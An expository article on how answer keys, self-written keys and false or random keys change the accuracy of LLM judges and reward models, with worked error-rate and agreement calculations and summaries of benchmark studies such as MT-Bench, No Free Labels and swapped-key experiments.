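# Does showing a grader the answers bias its judgment? Answer keys, candidate lists and open-ended grading by LLM judges and reward models

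## What a grader can be shown, and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades a response to a question, either by giving it a mark or by ruling it correct or incorrect. LLM judges became common because human evaluation is expensive and slow, as Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Judging the Judges*, and because programs that look for an exact string miss right answers that are worded differently. This happens more often with chat models, which tend to be wordy. Judges now score models on benchmarks, mark students' work, check factual claims and supply rewards in training. For each use, somebody has to decide what the judge may read besides the response. An answer key can correct a judge that does not know the answer, but it can also lead a judge to pass a wrong answer that resembles the key or fail a right one that does not.

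### Three ways to grade one response

Take the question "Which planet has the most known moons?" and the response "Saturn, by a wide margin".

In open-ended grading, also known as reference-free or blind grading, the judge sees only the question and the response. It must use what it learned in training to decide whether the response is correct, so a judge that ranks Jupiter first will fail the response.

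In reference-guided grading, the judge also reads a reference answer, or answer key, which the prompt presents as correct (here, "Saturn"). The judge then only has to compare the response with the key, which it can do without knowing anything about moons. A human expert or another model may write the key, or the judge may write it before grading, which makes it a self-generated reference. For longer work, the key may be a marking scheme, a list of the steps or facts that earn or lose marks.

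The third setup adds a candidate list of other answers to the same question, with no indication of which is right: "Jupiter", "Saturn", "Saturn", "Uranus". Two of the four agree with the response, which is some evidence in its favour. The strength of that evidence depends on where the answers came from, since four samples from one model can easily repeat the same mistake.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) formally distinguishes the first two setups. An open-ended judge must decide whether the response belongs to the set of all correct answers, while a judge with a reference need only decide whether the response is equivalent to that reference, given the question. The second task is usually easier, but not always. If an exercise asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a judge can look for the cycle directly. Comparing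 the response with one sample graph is computationally harder and would mark every other valid graph wrong.

Grades matter more when a model learns from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. A verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs a program against a set of tests, and issues a reward of 1 or 0. Some verifiers are language models, and their rewards come from reference-guided grading.

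### False acceptances, false rejections and the pass rate

A judge that rules responses correct or incorrect can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance, or false positive, is a wrong response that the judge rules correct. The typical case is a near-miss answer, which resembles a right one in form, wording or most of its steps. A false rejection, or false negative, is a correct response that the judge rules wrong. The false acceptance rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that pass, and the false rejection rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that fail. (Papers on error detection often count a raised flag as the "positive", which swaps the two names.)

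Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 30% are correct, and the judge has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5%.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Wrong responses | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

The observed pass rate is 42.5%, well above the true 30%, and about a third of the passes are wrong. With p for the true share of correct responses, the general formula is

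observed pass rate = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × p,

which here gives 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.425.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation and shows that the same judge can overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's. The observed rate is too high when p is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and too low when p is above it. In the example that threshold is 80%, so a model that is right 90% of the time would score only 87.5%. Gaps between models also shrink, with a true difference of ten points appearing as 7.5 in the example.

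If both error rates are known, the formula can be reversed to recover the true accuracy of 30%: (0.425 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.30. Estimating those rates takes a sample that humans have also graded. For a judge with an FPR of 30%, an FNR of 10% and an observed pass rate of 30%, Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-graded responses narrow the confidence interval for the true accuracy to under ten points. The divisor, 1 − FPR − FNR, is small for a weak judge, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. With a divisor of 0.1, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

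The formula also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. This is often untrue of real judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. An FPR measured on one model's answers may therefore be very different from the FPR on another's.

### Agreement, marks and rankings

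Many studies report a single figure for how well a judge agrees with human graders. Percentage agreement is a poor choice for this. The judge in the table agrees with the truth on 845 of 1,000 responses, but a judge that failed every response would agree on 700.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each passed answers at random at their own pass rate. In the example, chance agreement is 0.425 × 0.30 + 0.575 × 0.70 = 0.53, so kappa is (0.845 − 0.53) / 0.47, or about 0.67. Kappa is zero for the judge that fails everything. Scott's pi uses the same formula but computes chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates, which gives 0.66 here. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their paper and switched to pi because of theoretical objections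 to kappa. On trivia questions, they found judges with more than 90% plain agreement whose overall scores still differed from the human scores by more than ten points.

Marks on a scale need other measures. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's mark and the human's, ignoring direction. If a teacher awards three essays 4, 6 and 9 out of ten and the judge awards 6, 8 and 10, the mean absolute error is (2 + 2 + 1) / 3, or about 1.7 marks, even though both put the essays in the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement in order. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, and it equals 1 when two graders produce the same order and −1 when one reverses the other's.

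A grader can rank models almost exactly as humans do while agreeing with them much less on individual answers. Thakur and colleagues tested a crude rule that passes any response containing a reference answer as a substring. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by Scott's pi, was only 0.64, but its ranking of nine models had a 0.99 correlation with the human ranking. A judge that is uniformly too strict can still pick the best model, but its scores will understate how good that model is. In RLVR the individual verdicts are the reward, so a grader that ranks whole models well may still give many wrong rewards.

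### Whether the response is true, and whether it matches the key

All of these measures need a standard of correctness, and studies use two: truth and agreement with the key. The two coincide when a question has one answer and the key is good, so they are easy to confuse.

The moon question shows how the two standards can differ. Newly discovered moons put Jupiter ahead of Saturn for a few months in early 2023, until further discoveries put Saturn back in front. An answer key written that spring would list "Jupiter". The response "Saturn" is true today but doesn't match that key, so a judge that passes it is right by the first standard and wrong by the second.

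Some evaluations explicitly require the judge to match answers to a key. The judge prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for reference-based reward systems, includes the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself". Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, go further and define a correct verdict as one that follows the given key, even after they have replaced the true key with a false one. This definition is sensible for testing whether a judge obeys its instructions, and keys sometimes need to override what a model learned in training. But it counts a judge's refusal to pass a false answer as a failure, while a study of truthfulness would count the same refusal as a success.

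A key can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers to open questions that were incorrect according to the dataset's reference-based labels but that human annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts instead scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

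The choice of standard affects how much credit a reference deserves. On competition mathematics, where keys are mostly sound, Chandak and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek-V3 reached a Scott's pi of 0.72 when it judged responses unaided and 0.98 when it matched them against the key. The pattern was similar on two sets of expert-level science and general knowledge questions, but there the human graders had also compared the responses with the key, because few people could grade such material from their own knowledge. Neither the judge nor the human graders would therefore have noticed an error in the key. Chandak and colleagues also kept only questions that two annotators considered to have a unique answer, which removed more than half of the original material. Their result is strong evidence that models can match well, but weaker evidence about questions with several good answers.

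*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of answers. A judge with the reference reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on right and on wrong answers) of 0.919, against 0.852 for a judge with the relevant background knowledge and 0.645 for one with neither. The paper notes that part of the reference's lead is mechanical, since a correct answer in that test repeats the reference. Such a test gives little idea of how the judge would treat a correct answer that looks different.

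### When a changed verdict is bias

A judge that changes its verdict after reading a key is not necessarily biased, because a correct key is evidence. Suppose the judge gives a response a 60% chance of being right, and then reads a key that disagrees. If such keys are right 95% of the time and the question has only one answer, Bayes' rule cuts the chance to about 7%, and the judge should fail the response. If the "key" were instead an answer picked at random from another exam, the chance should stay near 60%. A judge distorts the grade when it shifts towards an irrelevant or wrong item.

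The clearest cases of distortion come from research on people. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman called it anchoring. People start from an initial value and adjust it too little, so their estimates are biased towards it. People can also produce the starting point themselves. High school students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median estimate of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512.

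Any pull that a wheel of fortune has on an estimate about the United Nations is an error, because the wheel carries no information about the subject, whereas an answer key usually carries a lot of information and should influence a grader to some extent. For graders, anchoring therefore has to mean that something shown earlier pulls the judgment towards it by more than its value as evidence warrants. The hard part is measuring how much pull is warranted.

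Experiments on language models show why. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no anchoring in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B when it estimated known facts, and almost total anchoring when it estimated quantities for invented commodities. For the invented commodities, the anchor was the only clue available, and Bose notes that the pattern fits rational use of it as well as it fits bias. Confidence seems to matter too. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong but moved toward them when unsure, even if they had been right.

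Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separates the two readings by presenting identical numbers under different labels. For each factual quantity the model sees a high anchor (1.5 times the truth) or a low one (the truth divided by 1.5), and the prompt attributes the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. The anchoring index is

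[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

The index is 0 if the model ignores the anchors and 1 if it adopts them. With a true value of 100, estimates of 110 and 95 give an index of about 0.18. Under the random label, that 0.18 is distortion. If the reliable label raises the index to 0.77, the difference of 0.59 reflects the model's response to the stated source. Jhang calls this difference source selectivity. High selectivity does not make a model accurate, because both anchors miss the truth by a factor of 1.5 under either label, and the model can be relying on a label that is undeserved.

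Studies of answer keys can use the same logic, treating the key as the anchor. Lee, Hwang and colleagues built false keys, some plausible and some random. For a question about a goalkeeper whose true key is Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible false key is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random one is Joyce John II, who never played football. Using such substitutions alongside a condition with no key helps distinguish between several explanations.

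| Key in the prompt | What a comparison with the other conditions can reveal |
|---|---|
| None | How well the judge grades from its own knowledge |
| Correct | The total gain from a key, whether the judge weighs it or merely copies it |
| Wrong but plausible | Whether the judge follows a key that conflicts with the truth |
| Unrelated to the question | Whether any text under the label "reference answer" changes the grades |

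A careful judge and a credulous one will both agree with a correct key, but the wrong key can distinguish them. The unrelated key tests whether the content of a key matters. If it improved grading as much as a correct key did, the content could not be the reason for the improvement.

When a grader is shown an earlier verdict instead of an answer key, the experimenter can make that verdict uninformative. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had judges grade fixed texts with no background information, with a note that the text was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random. A random score carries no information about the text's quality, so any average shift relative to the first condition is distortion. But the prompt presented the score as a genuine earlier evaluation, and a sensible human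 grader might have given it some weight. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention research on human raters in which earlier scores helped because the individual ratings were noisy.

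## Chat benchmarks graded with no key, a model's own key, a human key and a wrong key

Even when an LLM judge has no answer key, the response it is grading can mislead it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found this while building MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark graded by an LLM. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, coding, reasoning and maths. GPT-4, the main judge, sometimes accepted wrong answers to elementary maths problems. This was partly because models of that period were weak at maths and often could not work out the answer. But GPT-4 also misjudged a problem it could solve on its own, and went wrong only when it saw other models' solutions.

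### MT-Bench's model-written keys

Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. A chain-of-thought prompt told GPT-4 to work through the problem step by step before grading. A reference-guided prompt gave it an answer it had written without seeing the responses. The test used ten maths questions and the answers of two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per prompt. It made 14 false acceptances with the default prompt, 6 with chain of thought and 3 with the reference.

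The drop from 14 to 3 is large enough to take seriously even in such a small test. The gap between 6 and 3 is too small for that, particularly since the 20 verdicts come from only ten questions. The count also leaves out false rejections, so a judge that failed every answer would have had a perfect score. The result is still interesting because the key contained nothing that GPT-4 could not have worked out while grading. The most likely reason for the improvement is that GPT-4 had settled on an answer before the wrong solutions could influence it.

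This only works if the model's own answer is right. MT-Bench uses GPT-4's answers as the standard keys for its maths and reasoning questions, 40 in all if each turn counts separately. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked these keys by hand and found that 15 of the 40 were either incorrect or reached a correct final answer through invalid reasoning.

One faulty key concerns the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives an area of ½|0 − 3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4 wrote one of the terms as +3, got an area of 0, and concluded that the points lie on a line. A judge that follows this key will fail a model that answers 3 and pass one that makes the same mistake as GPT-4.

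### How *No Free Labels* compared five kinds of key

Krumdick and colleagues then measured how much the quality of a key matters. They corrected the 40 MT-Bench keys and added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-turn conversations. Financial analysts wrote the questions and answers from scratch, and each question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. One question is how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. In the key, the expense for the first nine months is $7,875, of which the company still owes $4,875 after an initial payment of $3,000.

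Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and were told to mark a response incorrect if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, which probably makes every judge look somewhat better than in ordinary use.

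Five of the six models then served as judges. Gemma was left out because it could not keep to the required output format. In single grading, the judge ruled one response correct or incorrect in each of 1,036 cases. In pairwise grading, it chose the more correct response in each of 604 pairs, where annotators had passed one response and failed the other. Each verdict was the majority of five runs. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

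The judges worked under five conditions:

- no key
- a self-generated key, which nobody had checked
- a human key, written and verified by people
- a wrong key, which a person had made by editing the human key so that it kept its style but reached a different final answer
- a random key, which belonged to another question

Every prompt that included a key also contained the sentence "The reference answer is always correct," even when the key was wrong or random.

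The annotators saw the human key too. Their guidelines asked them to report any errors in it, but to "always enter the grade as if the reference is correct". They also had to fail a response if its intermediate steps did not match the key, even when its final answer did. Agreement with the annotators is therefore partly agreement with the key, so a judge given the same key has an advantage over a judge without one.

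The expert keys contain errors too. In a question about structured finance, one key starts from an appraised value of $550,744,248.99, but the question gives $550,750,000. The key to the follow-up question gives 33.24% for a division that comes to 33.26%. Rounding to a whole percent removes both errors, but a more serious one could have carried over into the labels.

### Questions the judge could not answer

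*LiveBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, had hypothesised that a model that struggles with a hard problem will also struggle to tell whether an answer to it is correct. It considered judges without a key unsuitable for tasks such as competition maths and logic puzzles, because they made so many errors in a preliminary test. Krumdick and colleagues could examine the link question by question, because each judge had also answered the questions itself and the annotators had graded its answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the annotators, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had not.

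| Judge | Own answer to the question | Pairs: no key | Pairs: own key | Pairs: human key | Single: no key | Single: own key | Single: human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
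| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

When GPT-4o graded pairs with its own answer as the key, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. With a human key, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Without a human key, all five judges graded poorly on questions they had answered incorrectly, and adding one closed most of the gap.

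Some comparisons in the table change two things at once. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B's kappa on pairs falls from 0.78 with a human key on questions it could answer to 0.14 with its own key on questions it could not. With the human key on those harder questions, its kappa is 0.63, so the loss comes mostly from the bad key rather than the difficulty of the questions.

A correct key brought GPT-4o back to 0.83 on the same questions, which suggests that the judge mainly lacked the answer. The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder than the rest, and responses to them might be harder to grade, but if that were the main cause of the drop, the key could not have had this effect.

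The pairwise columns are safer for comparing easy questions with hard ones. One response in each pair is always right, whereas in single grading the share of right responses changes with question difficulty, and kappa is sensitive to that share. This probably explains why GPT-4o, in single grading with a human key, appears to do better on questions it got wrong (0.81) than on those it got right (0.59). Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of passes that were deserved with the share of correct responses that passed. On that measure the figures are nearly the same, at 0.84 and 0.86. The margins of error are also wide, reaching about ±0.14 for GPT-4o's single grading of the questions it got wrong.

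### A weak judge with a good key

A small model with a human key can grade better than a much stronger model with no key. Across all questions in single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human key reached a kappa of 0.63, against 0.47 for GPT-4o with no key. A second version of the prompt, which Krumdick and colleagues wrote from scratch, gave the same two figures. The advantage is less certain on pairs, where the F1 scores were 0.85 for Qwen and 0.82 for GPT-4o, a difference within the margin of error.

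GPT-4o led in single grading when it had no key and relied on its own knowledge, but with human keys it reached a kappa of only 0.68, against 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing a judge by how well it answers questions may therefore not yield the one that grades best with a key.

For a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, these results support paying for keys before paying for a larger judge. An hour of expert time per question is expensive, but the same key can be used to grade every model tested.

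Even with a good key, a judge can make mistakes, especially on long responses. *LiveBench* assumed that a judge with the correct answer would "of course" be able to tell whether a response was right, and the results of Chandak and colleagues show that this is nearly true for short answers. In tests for *U-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of university-level mathematics, the best F1 score for a judge given the correct answer was 81.5% among ordinary models and 90.1% among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

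Among the ordinary models used as *U-MATH* judges, proprietary ones tended to be strict, so they caught wrong responses more reliably than they recognised right ones. Qwen models, especially those specialised in mathematics, tended to be lenient. Two judges with the same key can therefore give the same responses noticeably different pass rates.

### What happens when the key is wrong or unrelated

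The results so far show that a correct key helps. Krumdick and colleagues used the wrong and random keys to test whether judges rely on a key more than they should. The next table combines the results of all five judges, but only on the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. It includes one more kind of key, a GPT-4o answer that human annotators confirmed as correct.

| Key | Kappa, all questions | Judge's own answer right | Judge's own answer wrong |
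|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, confirmed correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

When given a wrong key, judges rejected many correct responses but accepted few incorrect ones. A correct response conflicts with the altered key, so the judge fails it. An incorrect response usually conflicts with the key too, unless it happens to contain the same mistake, so the judge rightly fails it.

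The random key did not have this effect. Its overall kappa of 0.50 is about the same as the 0.46 for no key. In both groups of questions it scored slightly below no key, but the differences are within the margin of error. So the judges mostly ignored a text unrelated to the question, even though the prompt called it the correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, by contrast, were influenced by the wheel of fortune. The label "reference answer" did nothing by itself, so the benefit of a human key comes from what the key contains.

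Whether the wrong key biased the judges depends on the standard. They did badly by the kappas in the table, which measure agreement with annotators who used the true key. But the prompt had told the judges that the key was always correct. In single grading, a judge that followed this instruction perfectly would fail almost every response and get a kappa of about zero, so a low kappa partly reflects following the instruction. Judges still passed some correct responses, mostly because of reasoning errors such as claiming that the response matched the key when it did not, although GPT-4o sometimes identified the key as wrong and overruled it.

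A grader that follows its key is not very reassuring to someone who runs a benchmark. A key with a subtle mistake can do more harm than no key or a key to the wrong question, because the mistake is hard to notice. The triangle key from MT-Bench, for example, has the right format and formula but one wrong sign.

The confirmed GPT-4o keys help separate the effect of a key being correct from the effect of a human having written it. They scored 0.61, against 0.69 for the human keys, and the margins of error overlap. Replacing a correct human key with a correct machine-written one lowers the score by at most a small fraction of the 0.48 lost with a wrong key. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a model can write the keys as long as people verify them.

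The labels give human keys a head start because the annotators worked from them, but most of the gain from having a key does not depend on sharing the annotators' exact document. Judges given GPT-4o's answers, which the annotators had not worked from, still did much better than judges with no key. Some doubt remains, because the annotators had used the human key when they confirmed GPT-4o's answers. The test also covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer, so it doesn't show how to obtain a key when every available model fails.

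### Keys that a judge writes for itself

A judge can write its own key without human help, and Zheng and colleagues had good results with this method. In the *No Free Labels* experiment, all five judges improved with their own keys on pairs whose questions they had answered correctly, and Phi-4 went from 0.67 to 0.88. On questions the judges had got wrong, their own keys lowered the pairwise kappa for four of the five, mostly by small amounts, and raised it for none. The results for single grading were mixed.

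One would expect this if writing its own key mainly keeps a judge from being misled by the response. The key helps the judge use what it already knows, but can't add knowledge it lacks. When the judge doesn't know the answer, its key is a guess that the prompt describes as always correct.

Over all questions in single grading, a self-generated key raised Phi-4's kappa from 0.27 to 0.47 but lowered its F1 from 0.78 to 0.74. The two measures can move in opposite directions because F1 doesn't count wrong responses that the judge correctly fails, so F1 alone would suggest that the key did slight harm. The figures are consistent with a judge that was very lenient without a key and stricter with one, catching many more wrong responses but also failing more right ones.

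A second drawback of self-generated keys is that judges may favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, but their data were too limited to settle the question. Krumdick and colleagues instead compared how often a judge passed its own wrong responses with how often it passed wrong responses from other models.

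On average, judges graded their own answers more leniently than other models' answers, both with every kind of key and without one. This gap was especially large with no key and with a self-generated key, and Krumdick and colleagues think the self-generated key made it worse. A human key reduced both the gap and the overall error rates.

This can happen even if the judge has no preference for its own work. A model that has learned a false formula will use it in both its response and its key, so the two will match. The key was the judge's own answer to the question, so a judge grading itself was comparing two identical or very similar answers. That comparison would expose a different model's mistake but not the judge's own.

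The problem is most serious when a benchmark ranks the judge alongside other models, because the judge's errors then raise its own score but not its competitors'. Even a verified key from one of the competing models could give that model some advantage, a question Krumdick and colleagues left to later work.

### Newer judges and the habit of over-crediting

All the judges in these experiments are now old. GPT-4o answered 68% of the BFF-Bench questions correctly and Yi 1.5 34B only 36%, so a key could help them on many questions. A current model would get far fewer wrong, and a key would make less difference to its average score. The *U-MATH* results are consistent with this, since reasoning models improved at both solving problems and judging solutions. But people build new benchmarks to be hard for the newest models, and on those questions a key may help a current judge as much as it helped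 GPT-4o on BFF-Bench.

More recent work still finds that judges over-credit answers when they have no key. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges on open-ended responses in three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task it would grade, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to pass incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings.

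That figure is the most extreme result in their experiments, not a typical rate. To check whether the reversed verdicts were better, Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of them with human annotations and found that they generally agreed. In their tests, then, the keys seem to have improved the judges' verdicts more often than they worsened them.

This leniency also narrows the measured gaps between models. By the pass-rate formula, a judge that passes half of all wrong responses and 95% of right ones would shrink a true gap of 60 points to 27.

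Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with answer keys before grading without them. If adding the keys changes the verdicts a great deal, the judge probably cannot grade the material reliably without them. The sample needs checked keys, since a faulty key would also change the verdicts.

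## Factual questions whose key contradicts what the judge believes

In tests by Krumdick and colleagues, judges mostly followed a wrong key, but the questions were finance and maths problems to which the judges often had no firm answer. On a short factual question, a judge may already have a firm answer before it reads the key. Lee and colleagues tested this case in January 2026 by replacing correct keys with false ones and counting how often judges still graded by the key.

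### Four pairings of key and response

Each question had an original key, a swapped key, and two responses, one matching each key. For "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book?", the original key is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped key is Bing Russell, an American actor. The judge graded each response against each key, and a verdict counted as right if it followed the key.

| Key in the prompt | Response names | Required verdict |
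|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The first two rows show accuracy with the original key, and the last two show accuracy with the swapped key. The accuracy gap is the original-key accuracy minus the swapped-key accuracy. A judge that only compares the response with the key has a gap near zero. A judge that ignores the key and grades by the truth scores 100% with the original key and 0% with the swapped one, a gap of 100 points.

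Lee and colleagues took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. GPT-4o wrote the responses as full sentences, and people checked the swaps and the responses. The thirteen judges were three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models.

The false keys were either random or plausible, as in the goalkeeper example. A random key was another answer of the same type from the same question set. GPT-5 wrote the plausible keys, and Lee and colleagues kept one only if none of the thirteen judges accepted it as true, so these keys also contradicted what the judges believed.

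The main prompt was a template that OpenAI published for grading short factual answers. It calls the key the "gold target" and tells the judge to fail any response that contradicts it. It gives no instruction for when the judge thinks the gold target is wrong.

### What the judges did with a false key

The table shows results on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns break down the verdicts under the swapped key. A judge that followed the key would score 100% in the first of these columns and 0% in the second.

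| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Passes the response that matches the swapped key | Passes the true response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
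| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | over 90% | under 10% |

Lee and colleagues stress that judges often reject a response even when it repeats the key. GPT-4o, for example, rejected 86% of the responses that matched the swapped key. It also rejected 85% of the true responses, presumably because they contradicted the key. In effect, a response had to agree with both the key and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which few responses could do when the key was false.

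The small reasoning version of Qwen 3 did nearly the opposite. It passed most responses that matched the key and also most that were true, as if either were enough. Its accuracy of 58.3% is not far from GPT-4o's 49.8%, but judged against the key, its mistakes are mostly false acceptances, while GPT-4o's are mostly false rejections.

The breakdown also explains why these results differ so much from those of Krumdick and colleagues. GPT-4o did worst when a false key was paired with a response that repeated it. Their test had almost no such pairs, because real answers rarely contained the error edited into the key. Both experiments paired false keys with true responses, and in both GPT-4o usually followed the key.

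Plausible swaps produced much smaller gaps than random ones. GPT-4o's gap was 22.0 points on SciQ, against 48.7 with random swaps, and 8.4 on FreshQA, against 32.8. Benchmark writers are unlikely to make errors as implausible as the random swaps, so the smaller figures are a better guide to what a mistaken key would do in practice. Lee and colleagues also tried keys of the wrong type, such as "Paris" for a question about a goalkeeper. These widened the gap for most judges, and even GPT-5 lost 12.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 2.8 for a random key of the right type.

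### Whether prior belief is the cause

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' reliance on what they learned in training. In their most direct test, they took the questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key (327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions for GPT-4o) and used the judge's answer as the swapped key. The accuracy gap nearly disappeared. Judges can therefore follow a swapped key when they agree with it, so trouble with the instructions or the output format is unlikely to explain the failures.

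This test suggests that the judges followed the key when their own answers were wrong, which is slightly different from what Lee and colleagues claim. On these questions, the *original* key is the one that contradicts the judge. If any contradiction made a judge ignore the key, accuracy should have fallen with the original key, and the gap would have been large but reversed. Instead, the gap was near zero. Perhaps the judges were less confident in their wrong answers, or recognised the right answer when the key supplied it. Some of the disagreements were also slight, as when GPT-4o answered "secularism" and the key was "separationism".

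The other evidence fits this narrower reading, that a judge resists a key when it is confident the key is false. Every judge had a larger gap when the swapped key was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. A judge can be confident that Dwayne Johnson did not play the Elephant Man, but it may have no information about Jeong Ji-u, the swapped answer to a question about a Malaysian politician's father. On FreshQA, gaps were small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change. With random swaps, GPT-4o also had a much larger gap on SciQ, where its own answers disagreed with the original key on 96 of 1,000 questions, than on PopQA, where they disagreed on 355 of 1,000. Another explanation for this last difference, offered by Lee and colleagues, is that a swapped name still makes sense in a "who" question, whereas a swapped science answer often reads as nonsense.

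They also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly with the standard prompt but switched to a wrong verdict when it had to reason first. In every case, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to override the key in its written reasoning. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the response repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan. All 50 cases were selected because they failed, so they show how an override happens but not how common it is.

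Prior beliefs also affect judges on tasks without a short answer key. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that rate how persuasive a text is. They attributed 88% of the failures they analysed to ratings inflated by the judge's own beliefs, and found the same limitation in essay grading and debate judging.

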